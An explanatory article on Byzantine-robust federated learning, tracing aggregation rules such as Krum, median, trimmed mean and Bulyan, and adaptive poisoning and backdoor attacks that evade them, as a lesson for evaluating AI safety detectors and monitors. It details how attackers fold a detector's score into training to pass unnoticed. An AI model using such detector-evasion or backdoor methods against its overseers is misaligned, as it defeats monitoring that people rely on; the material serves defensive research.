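# Learned safety detectors tested only against expected attacks, and the record of Byzantine-robust federated learning

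## Federated learning, detectors and adaptive attacks

A safety detector is a rule or trained model that scores an item and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The item may be a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or one computer's contribution to a shared training run. Developers usually test a detector on a collection of known attacks and report the share it catches. A detector that catches close to 100% of them can still fail against the first opponent who studies it, because that opponent can use an attack outside the collection. Researchers have met this problem many times in Byzantine-robust federated learning, the study of how to train one model on many people's computers when some of those computers may be hostile. The field's record goes back to 2017 and includes proofs, attacks and repeated tests of the same defenses, so it is useful to study before judging the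 detectors now used with AI systems.

### One round of training

Federated learning trains one shared model on many clients' private data. The clients, which may be phones or organizations such as hospitals and banks, send model updates to a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues, who worked at Google, coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph without collecting it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" recognizer among the early uses, and divides a training round into five steps.

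A model is, for this purpose, a long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them little by little to reduce the model's errors. The server first selects some clients, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. It sends them the current parameters, w. Each client k then trains on its own data and arrives at slightly different parameters, wₖ. It returns the difference uₖ = wₖ − w, a vector with one entry for every parameter, and this vector is the client's update. The server combines the updates by an aggregation rule, which in the simplest case is the plain average, and adds the result to the model:

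w(new) = w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the number of examples it holds, but the principle is the same. The next round starts from the new parameters. Avent and colleagues report that a round on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of a million or more, and that training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

Two features of this arrangement matter for security. First, clients' data are heterogeneous (drawn from different distributions), so honest updates differ from one another. For example, a person who writes in two languages produces different updates to the keyboard model from a person who writes in one. McMahan and colleagues allow for the extreme case, in which the error on one client's data is an arbitrarily bad approximation of the error on all clients' data. Second, the server cannot see the data behind an update.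 Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This protects clients' privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking individual updates for anything strange.

### One hostile client in five

Suppose five clients each send a single number in place of a long vector. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 4.0. The fifth is hostile and wants the average to be −10. The total must then be −50, so the hostile client sends −54, and the server computes (4.0 − 54) / 5 = −10. The client can produce any other average U by sending 5U − 4.0.

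Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server computes any weighted sum of the clients' vectors, with no weight equal to zero, a single client that knows the other vectors can make the result equal any vector it chooses. The one-line proof solves the equation for that client's vector, so choosing different nonzero weights does not prevent the attack. A client that does not know the other vectors cannot hit a target exactly, but it can still ruin the average by sending a very large vector.

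The literature calls such a participant a Byzantine client, a name from older research on faults in distributed computing. A Byzantine client may send anything, through fault or malice, so the term covers a broken phone as well as a skilled attacker. A defense that tolerates Byzantine clients must therefore cope with the worst vector anyone could send.

Among the five numbers, −54 is an obvious outlier, and the median is still 1.0. Most defenses therefore replace the average with a rule that ignores or limits outlying updates. They assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the participants, or some smaller stated share, are hostile. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) gives the usual condition as M/K < 0.5, where M of the K clients are Byzantine. Many defenses also assume geometric separation, meaning that harmful items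 lie measurably far from harmless ones in the space the detector examines.

The second assumption is more fragile. If the hostile client sends 0.7 instead of −54, the average drops only from 1.0 to 0.94, but 0.7 could easily come from an honest client with unusual data, and the attacker may be able to push in the same direction in many rounds. Heterogeneous data makes hostile updates harder to detect and makes some honest ones look hostile. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing such defenses, warn that when clients' data differ strongly, robust rules can discard honest updates as outliers, which harms training.

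### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defense. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, but its reasoning is general. Without a threat model, a claim of security is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

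In federated learning, the attacker usually has one of two goals. One is to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, which can go unnoticed. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, because it has no reliable benchmark for its own application.

The other goal is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Some backdoors are triggered by a small pattern that the attacker must add to an image. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) concentrates on semantic backdoors, which work on unmodified inputs. Its examples include a classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds and a keyboard that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. The attacker wants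 the model to stay accurate on its main task, so a server can't detect the backdoor by monitoring overall accuracy.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. Blanchard and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and the honest clients' vectors, and who can coordinate all hostile clients. A weaker attacker knows the rule but sees only the data on the devices it controls. The model itself is hard to hide in federated learning, because the server sends it to every client it selects, and an attacker who has broken into one of those clients can read it.

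An attacker's options depend on how deeply it controls a device. In data poisoning, it changes only the training examples, and the device's ordinary software computes the update. In model poisoning, it writes the update directly. Model poisoning is much more powerful because bad data cannot produce every possible update vector. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1 whatever the data. An attacker who writes the update directly can replace that gradient with any number. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to make a backdoor work half the time with model poisoning, compared with 400 with data poisoning.

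The last item is the share of hostile clients, which is far higher in the research literature than in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier work on attacks that ruin accuracy assumed 20% to 50%. For systems running on large numbers of phones, they consider at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Gboard has around a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control about 250 million phones. In their experiments, even the plain average held up much better at realistic shares than the five-client example suggests. That example fits a consortium of five banks better than a keyboard app. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely there too, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

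### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A server that discards updates too far from the others is running a detector, with the distance as the score and the cutoff as the threshold. The same terms apply to systems that oversee AI models. In this setting, a classifier is a trained model that scores prompts or answers for harm. A probe is a small classifier whose input is another model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes while producing its answer. A monitor is a system that reviews a model's reasoning or actions and raises an alarm, and it may contain classifiers or probes.

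A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and its false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Volume usually limits how far an operator can lower it. If a service handles ten million harmless messages a day, a false positive rate of 1% produces 100,000 false alarms daily, so the operator may have to choose a much higher threshold and accept a higher miss rate.

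Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

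A detector with a high AUROC can still miss every attack of a particular type. Suppose a detector scores 95% of the harmful test items above every harmless item and the other 5% below every harmless item. Its AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch the 5% also flags every harmless item. If the harmful items in actual use resemble those in the test, the detector misses one in twenty. If an attacker finds out what the 5% have in common and sends only items of that type, the detector misses all of them, even though its AUROC on the test set is still 0.95.

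### Listed attacks and permitted attacks

This is the central problem, and a little notation makes it exact. Fix a detector and a threshold. Let P be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, and let L be the smaller set of attacks that the developers list in their test. For an attack a, write m(a) for the detector's miss rate on the harmful items that a produces. Then

average of m(a) over L ≤ largest m(a) in L ≤ supremum of m(a) over P

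The supremum is the miss rate of the worst attack in P, or the value that the miss rates approach if no single attack is the worst. Static evaluation tests a defense on a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to that defense, so it measures the left or the middle term. Security depends on the right term, which can equal or exceed the middle one, and the test results alone can't establish an upper bound on it below 100%. For example, a detector may miss 1% of the items from each of twenty listed attacks and 90% of the items from a twenty-first. The same inequality holds in federated learning, with lost accuracy in place of the miss rate.

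Testing more items from the same source does little to close the gap between test results and performance under attack. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random and may go straight to the failing case. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure robustness by taking the largest loss that any permitted change to each input can cause, then averaging these losses over inputs.

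Testing a defense against more attacks helps, within limits. González and colleagues' library runs every attack the user names against an aggregation rule and reports the worst result. Two of the built-in attacks also tune their own strength to the rule they face. In one of their experiments, a rule did well against one attack and badly against two others, which a test with a single attack could have missed. But the "worst-case" score covers only the attacks the user listed. Many published evaluations are narrower still. *Decoding FL Defenses*, a survey of 50 papers proposing federated learning defenses, found that about 40% used simplistic attacks and about 30% tested only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which models are hard to poison anyway.

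An adaptive attack is one designed or optimized against the particular defense it faces. The attacker already knows the defense and searches P for something that gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a defense should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to its design and has ample computing power. The assumption that the attacker knows the design is much older than machine learning. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher remain secure even if the system fell into enemy hands, as long as the key stayed secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to learned defenses. They allow the defender a small secret, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random choices that the defense makes afresh each time can qualify, but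 the choice of algorithm does not.

The worst case over P is usually impossible to compute, so adaptive testers search for strong attacks and report the strongest they find. A successful attack proves that the defense fails, but an unsuccessful search shows only that these testers didn't find one, which is stronger evidence the harder they tried. Only a proof can give an upper bound on the right-hand side of the inequality, and only under the proof's assumptions.

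The result also depends on what the threat model includes in P. If P contains everything, no defense survives, since an attacker who can rewrite the server's software can bypass the aggregation rule. If P is too small, even a perfect score means little. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask attackers to stay within a defense's stated threat model. An attack from outside it may show that the defense is of little practical use, but it does not refute the claim. For example, if a rule is claimed to withstand attacks by fewer than half of the clients, a successful attack by 60% of them does not refute that claim, but one by 20% does, even if it uses updates that the rule's designers never thought to try.

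## 2017–2018: Aggregation rules that assume an honest majority

The algebra of the five-client example carries over to any weighted sum of vectors, which is how Blanchard and colleagues proved that no such sum withstands a hostile client. Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the clients' updates, and suppose the server computes

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

with every weight λᵢ different from zero. To make the result equal a chosen vector U, hostile client n sends

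Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Substituting this into the sum cancels every honest term and leaves F = U. The server could prevent this by setting λₙ to zero, but only if it already knew which client was hostile. A working defense has to judge the updates by comparing them with one another.

Researchers designed the early defenses for distributed stochastic gradient descent, a close relative of federated learning. In each round, every client uses a small random batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The server combines the estimates and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Blanchard and colleagues assume n clients, of which at most f are hostile. The honest clients draw their batches independently from the same data, so their estimates scatter around one true gradient g.

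### Krum

A server that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others can withstand one hostile client but not two. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, one hostile client sends 601, and another sends 101, the average of all seven numbers. The server picks 101 because the average always minimizes the sum of squared distances.

A safer rule averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, but finding them takes far too long. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, call this rule Brute and calculate that with 57 clients (n), 27 of them hostile (f), the server would have to compare about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups of updates. At a billion groups per second, one round would take more than five months.

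Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. It looks for an update in a crowd without searching through every possible crowd:

1. For each update Vᵢ, the server computes the squared distance ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² to every other update.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the score of Vᵢ.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

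In the example, n is 7 and f is 2, so each score covers the three nearest neighbors. An honest value of 1.0 scores 0.01, while 101 scores about 30,000. The malicious value of 601 no longer helps 101 get selected, because it is too far from the other values to be included in their scores.

Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, slightly more than an honest majority. Each score leaves out the f + 1 farthest updates. At most f clients are hostile, so an honest client's score leaves out at least one honest update, and any hostile update it includes is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest updates therefore limit every honest client's score. If Krum selects a hostile update, its score is no higher than the honest ones, so the same distances limit how far it can lie from the honest updates counted in its score. The proof needs the condition on n to guarantee that its score includes some honest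 updates.

The guarantee also depends on noise. Let d be the number of parameters and σ the standard deviation of an honest estimate in one coordinate (a coordinate is one entry of the vector). An honest update then lies at a typical distance of √d·σ from g. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's expected output lies within η·√d·σ of g, where

η = √( 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] )

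If η·√d·σ is smaller than the length of g, then the expected output E[F] satisfies

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0, with sin α = η·√d·σ / ‖g‖

The chosen update points on average less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, so the server tends to move downhill. Blanchard and colleagues call this property, combined with a technical limit on very large outputs, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. They use it to show that, under standard conditions on the step size and the error function, the model eventually reaches a region they call "almost flat", where the gradient is small compared with η·√d·σ.

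The noise condition is hard to meet. Dividing both sides by √d shows that a typical coordinate of the gradient must be more than η times as large as the noise in it. The formula gives η as about 18 for 39 clients with 9 hostile, and about 209 for 57 clients with 27 hostile. Larger batches reduce the noise only by the square root of the batch size, so if the noise from a single example is as large as the gradient, each client needs a batch of more than 330 examples in the first case and nearly 44,000 in the second.

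Krum also discards most of the honest clients' work because it keeps only one update per round. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, often with m = n − f. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower version that selects one update at a time and rescores the rest. They left a proof for the one-pass version as an open problem, and that version became more popular. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues gave what they describe as the first proof that the one-pass version is robust, nine years after Krum appeared.

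### The median and the trimmed mean

Krum accepts or rejects whole updates. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyzed two rules that treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The result can be a vector that no client sent. For example, the median of (1, 5), (2, 3) and (9, 4) is (2, 4). The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

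For the five clients who sent −54, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, a trimmed mean with β = 0.2 drops −54 and 1.1 and averages the others to about 0.97. If fewer than half of the clients are hostile, the median of a coordinate lies within the range of the honest values. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the operator to have an upper limit on the share of hostile clients, because β must be at least that share.

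Yin and colleagues asked how accurate such rules can be. Let each of n clients hold N examples from the same distribution, and let q be the share of hostile clients. For a strongly convex error function (a bowl with a single lowest point), the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is at most of the order

- q/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N for the median,
- q/√N + 1/√(nN) for the trimmed mean,

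leaving out constants, logarithms and the dimension d. They also proved that no method can do better than q/√N + 1/√(nN). With 100 clients, 10,000 examples each and 10% hostile, both of these terms equal 0.001. Recruiting more clients shrinks 1/√(nN), but the damage from hostile clients, q/√N, stays the same unless each client has more data.

The result for the median requires gradients with limited variance and skewness, and the result for the trimmed mean requires extreme values to be even rarer. Yin and colleagues warn that the dependence on d may not be the best possible. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), both rules are worse than the optimum by a factor of √d under a weaker assumption about the noise.

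### How a large change hides among a million small ones

The flaw that El Mhamdi and colleagues found in Krum comes from the same √d. A distance adds up the differences in all coordinates, so it can be the same for an update that differs slightly in every coordinate and one that differs enormously in a single coordinate.

In a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters, an honest update differs from the true gradient by about σ in each coordinate, so its distance from the gradient is about √1,000,000 · σ = 1,000σ. Two honest updates are farther from each other, about √2 · 1,000σ or 1,414σ, because both contain noise.

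The attacker averages the honest updates, which cancels most of the noise, and adds γ to one coordinate. The resulting hostile update is about √((1,000σ)² + γ²) from an honest update, or 1,345σ when γ = 900σ. It is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, even though one of its coordinates is off by 900 standard deviations and an honest client's would rarely be off by more than 3. The hostile update remains closer until γ reaches about 1,000σ, which is √d·σ.

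The attacker can raise γ further against Krum, because all hostile clients can send the same vector and become one another's nearest neighbors. With 27 hostile clients among 57, each score covers 28 neighbors. A hostile update has 26 identical copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbors add to its score. The same arithmetic then gives a γ of up to about 5,200σ, still far below the 209,000σ that Krum's theorem allows for these numbers.

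The attacker can estimate the gradient from its own data, without spying on anyone. El Mhamdi and colleagues also describe a variant that shifts every coordinate a little, for use against rules that measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate.

They tried the attack on two small image classifiers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 27 of 57 clients attacked for the first 50 rounds and then stopped. A model that used Krum had still not recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, 18 of 39 clients attacked a network of about a million parameters throughout training. Krum's accuracy was down 33% at round 1,000. Brute kept its accuracy in both tests, but it also failed on CIFAR-10 when the starting step size was changed.

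El Mhamdi and colleagues stress that none of this contradicts the convergence proofs. A neural network's error function has many flat regions, and the attack steers training into one that corresponds to a useless model. Krum's theorem probably did not apply to the MNIST test, because with batches of 83 images and η at 209, the theorem required the noise from a single image to be below about 4% of the gradient's length.

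### Bulyan

The median is a natural way to handle a single extreme coordinate, because it stays within the range of the honest values at that coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues combined it with Krum in a rule called Bulyan. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the update Krum picks into a selected set. Then, for each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the few values closest to it.

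Together, the two stages require n ≥ 4f + 3. Krum must have at least 2f + 3 updates to choose from each time it runs, so the server can select at most n − 2f − 2. The selected set may contain all f hostile updates, and the median is safe only if honest updates outnumber them, so the set must hold at least 2f + 1. The condition follows from n − 2f − 2 ≥ 2f + 1. This is the count in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). El Mhamdi and colleagues state the same condition but select n − 2f updates, which leaves Krum two updates short on the last pass.

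With 39 clients, Bulyan tolerates only 9 hostile ones to Krum's 18, but it limits how far an attacker can move a coordinate to about σ, compared with √d·σ under Krum. For a million parameters, that limit is a thousand times smaller. The proof divides the noise of the whole vector by √d, as if every coordinate had an equal share, so an attacker can move a coordinate further if its honest values are unusually noisy. Bulyan also keeps Krum's demanding noise condition, with the same η.

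El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack against Krum and Bulyan with 9 hostile clients among 39. On MNIST with a large step size, the attack ruined the model trained with Krum, while Bulyan performed as well as averaging only the honest updates. With a step size one fifth as large, the model trained with Krum still learned, but very slowly.

### What the designers tested and what they proved

| Rule | Hostile clients allowed | Honest updates must have | Treated as suspicious | Attacks in the original tests |
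|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | 2f + 2 < n | Same data source, noise small beside the gradient | Distance from the nearest updates | Random noise, reversed gradients |
| Median | Fewer than half | Same data source, limited variance and skewness | Extreme values in a coordinate | Flipped labels, random labels |
| Trimmed mean | Share of at most β, with β < ½ | Same data source, few extreme values | Extreme values in a coordinate | Flipped labels |
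| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | As for Krum | Distance, then extreme values | The one-coordinate attack |

Every theorem behind these rules covers an attacker who knows the system and coordinates all hostile clients, but the tests used much weaker attacks. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, added experiments with random noise and reversed gradients. Large vectors of either kind lie far from the honest updates, and a distance score handles that case best.

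Yin and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme values in their tests. Their hostile machines replaced each digit label y with 9 − y and then computed gradients normally, which is data poisoning, the weaker kind of attack. With 2 of 40 machines hostile, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, and the median restored it to 87.2%. With 1 of 10 machines hostile, a neural network's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.3% under averaging, compared with 87.4% under the median and 90.7% under the trimmed mean. The second test could not include collusion because it had only one hostile machine. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed an attack against existing rules, but they tested Bulyan, the rule they built to stop that attack, against no others.

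The theorems also have limits. With d parameters and n clients, Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median requires, among other things, that √(d·log(…)/n) stay below one half, where the logarithm grows with the total amount of data. A model with a million parameters would therefore need more than four million clients. Their experiments, with 10 to 40 machines and thousands of parameters or more, did not come close to meeting this condition. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to d.

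All of the proofs also assume that honest clients draw their data from the same source, which is usually untrue in federated learning. Larger batches reduce sampling noise but not real differences between clients, such as how two people type, so the noise condition may never hold however much each client computes.

Even where the conditions hold, the theorems limit only how far hostile clients can push the combined update or the learned parameters. For neural networks, they guarantee that training reaches a region with a small gradient, but not that the model there is accurate, and they don't cover backdoors. To conclude that a model is safe, a reader must also assume that an update close to the honest ones can't do much damage. Attacks in the following years exploited this assumption by keeping malicious updates close to the honest ones.

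Some early readers took the results as assurance that Krum would work in practice. NIPS has published the referees' reports on *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (NIPS, 2017). One referee, who had not checked the analysis, wrote that Krum was tolerant in theory and "reasonably so in practice". The same referee noted that the experiments used small datasets and that setting m = n − f in Multi-Krum assumes the number of hostile clients is known. Another referee voted against the paper because Krum was far less accurate than plain averaging when nobody attacked and did better only when about a third of the clients were hostile, a share the referee considered unrealistically high.

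## 2018–2021: Attacks designed from the defenses' assumptions

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers asked how much damage an update could do if it was close to the honest ones and contained no extreme values. They treated the server's rule as a set of conditions and looked for the most harmful update that satisfied them.

### Putting the detector into the attacker's training

Averaging dilutes one client's update among many others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this with what they call model replacement. Let w be the current model and X a backdoored model that the attacker has trained. The server multiplies the sum of all updates by η/n, where n is the total number of participants and η is a step size, and adds the result to w. Late in training the honest updates largely cancel one another, so the attacker sends

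u = γ(X − w), with γ = n/η

and the new model is approximately X. In their tests on CIFAR-10 images and on a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, γ was 100. One hostile client in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% and left accuracy on the main task unchanged. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest training continued.

An update a hundred times its natural size is easy to notice if the server can inspect updates at all. The attacker therefore trains X with a modified objective:

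L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

The first term measures errors on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. The second is the server's own anomaly score, such as the distance from the current model, and α sets the balance between them. Minimizing L produces a model that contains the backdoor and scores as normal on that detector. If the detector checks only the size of an update, the attacker can use a simpler method, which is to train the backdoored model without restriction and then scale the update to the largest size the server permits.

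The attacker can also choose a backdoor that needs only a small update. Updates were smallest for backdoors with rare contexts and common completions. One backdoor made the word predictor finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", which took an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" cut the length to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with "palatable" raised it to 89.5.

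Krum made the attack easier because it adopts one client's update whole. The attacker does not need to scale its update and can submit a backdoored model close to the current one. In a simulated round with 1,000 participants, the honest updates were so scattered that Krum was very likely to pick the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the clients. The median resists model replacement, but it reduced the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

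### A small step in the wrong direction

An update can be close to the true gradient and still point in the wrong direction. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) used this to design two attacks, one against the median and one against Krum.

Suppose the server takes the median of five clients' values. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is within the range of the honest values, as the theory requires, but has the wrong sign, so the server moves this parameter uphill. If hostile clients make up just under half of the total and all send values below the lowest honest one, the median is that lowest honest value. With 13 honest clients and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the lowest honest value averages about 1.7σ below the true gradient, so the attack reverses, on average,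 every coordinate whose gradient is smaller than that.

The attack on Krum uses small values instead of large ones. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.217, and three hostile clients all send −0.1. With n = 9 clients and f = 3 hostile, Krum's requirement 2f + 2 < n holds, and Krum scores each value by adding up its four smallest squared distances to the other values.

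| Update | −0.1 (hostile, three copies) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0244 | 0.0304 | 0.0436 | 0.1060 | 0.1440 | 0.2160 | 0.4320 |

Two of the four distances for a hostile update are zero, because two other clients sent the same value. The other two, to the honest values 0 and 0.02, give it a score of 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244. The lowest-scoring honest update, 0, scores 0.02² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.0304. Krum therefore selects −0.1, which moves the model in a direction that increases the loss.

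If the hostile clients had sent −2, each would have scored about 8.1 and Krum would have picked 0.14. This is why the original tests of Krum, which used large reversed gradients, missed the problem. Xie and colleagues suggest that the flipped labels used to test the median probably produced values on both sides of the honest ones. An effective attack puts all of its values on one side.

Xie and colleagues do not claim that the earlier theorems are wrong. For nine clients with three hostile, η is about 11, so Krum's noise condition requires the honest values to scatter by less than about 0.02. In the example they scatter by about 0.2, which violates the condition. But even a run that starts within the theorem's conditions eventually leaves them, because the gradient shrinks toward zero as training converges while the sampling noise remains.

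They confirmed both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, launching them only after training had made some progress. When 12 hostile clients sent a negative multiple of the honest average to a server using the median, training failed. Even sending zeros stopped the model from improving. Against Krum, 11 hostile clients succeeded when they sent negative multiples no larger than the honest average, but failed when they sent one ten times as large.

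### Staying within the honest spread

The attackers in *Fall of Empires* can see the honest clients' gradients. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't need this access. If all clients draw their data from the same source, as the theorems for these rules assume, the hostile clients can train honestly on their own data and use the results to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every parameter across all clients. They then all send μ + zσ, using the largest z that doesn't make them stand out.

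If 24 of 50 clients are hostile, they are two short of a majority, so they need two honest clients with values beyond the one they send. Sorted by size, the values are then 24 honest ones, 24 identical hostile ones and two more honest ones. The 25th and 26th values are both hostile, so the median is the value the attackers sent. To find z, Baruch and colleagues compute (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96 and look up the point below which 96% of a normal distribution lies, which is 1.75. This treats the two clients as a share of all 50, although only the 26 honest clients' values vary. Using two out of 26 instead gives a z of about 1.4. In their experiments they used 1.5 or less, to leave room for errors in the estimates.

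The same vector also defeats Krum. An update shifted by one σ in every coordinate is about as far from an honest update as two honest updates are from each other, so Krum can't identify it by distance. Sending identical copies lowers its score further. With 10 hostile clients among 51, nine of the 39 neighbors used to score each hostile update are at distance zero. Bulyan's second stage doesn't stop the attack either, because no single value is extreme.

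In a CIFAR-10 test with 51 clients, 20% of which were hostile and shifted their updates by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative losses, since the model reached only 59.6% without an attack, which puts Krum's accuracy at about 20%. Baruch and colleagues measured 20.9% when they made every client shift its update by the same amount, so Krum was probably choosing a hostile update in nearly every round.

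Plain averaging did best because it kept all the honest updates. If 20% of the clients shift their updates by σ, the average shifts by 0.2σ. The trimmed mean in these tests kept the 31 values nearest the median in each coordinate and discarded 20. The hostile values cluster near the middle, so nearly all the discarded values are honest, mostly from the opposite side. A rough calculation with normally distributed honest values gives a shift of about 0.5σ, 2.5 times that of the average. Bulyan has a similar weakness, because its first stage can raise the share of hostile updates from 20% to about a third before trimming.

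Averaging is still not safe. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could have one client send a huge vector while the others send the subtle update. The success of their backdoor version of the attack depended heavily on the settings. With a maximum shift of 0.2σ, a pattern in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image triggered the attacker's label 81% to 95% of the time under the three robust rules and 7% under averaging. With a larger shift on MNIST, the backdoor worked every time under averaging.

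### Searching for the largest change that passes

Baruch and colleagues used the same vector against every defense. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead stated the attack as an optimization problem that includes the server's rule. Let s hold, for each parameter, +1 if it would rise in this round without an attack and −1 if it would fall. The attacker chooses the hostile models to maximize

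sᵀ(w_before − w_after)

where w_before is the model the server would compute without the attack and w_after is the one it computes with it. The attacker therefore pushes each parameter against the direction in which training would move it, round after round.

Against Krum, the attacker submits w − λs, where w is the current model, along with near copies that serve as its neighbors. The attacker starts with a large λ, runs Krum locally, and halves λ until Krum selects the hostile model. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker sends values just beyond the honest range on the harmful side. The trimmed mean may discard all of these and still give a skewed result, because it discards equally many honest values from the other end. With 20 hostile clients among 100 and normally distributed honest values, the average of the remaining 60 is off by about 0.4 standard deviations.

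An attacker who cannot see the honest clients' models substitutes the results its own devices produce when they train honestly. Fang and colleagues tested the attack with and without access to those models, and compared it against two standard attacks. They used MNIST, a neural network and 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, with heterogeneous data. The table shows the share of test images that the final model misclassified.

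| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Flipped labels | Optimized, own devices only | Optimized, sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

A tester who used only the two standard attacks would have found no damage to Krum. These results are also consistent with the theorems, which bound how the error scales with the number of clients and examples. Fang and colleagues note that such bounds leave out constant factors, which can make a large difference to a real model.

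Hiding the rule from the attacker helped to varying degrees. In a test with a simpler classifier, updates optimized against Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%, and the median's from 13% to 18%. Updates optimized against the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum but raised the median's error to 20%.

In 2021, *Manipulating the Byzantine*, by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, made this kind of search simpler and stronger. The hostile update is the average of the honest updates the attacker knows, plus γ times a fixed harmful direction. The attacker tests three directions on a small simulated federation: the negative of the average, the negative of its signs, and the negative of each coordinate's standard deviation. The attacker keeps the most damaging one, then adjusts γ to find the largest value that the server's rule accepts.

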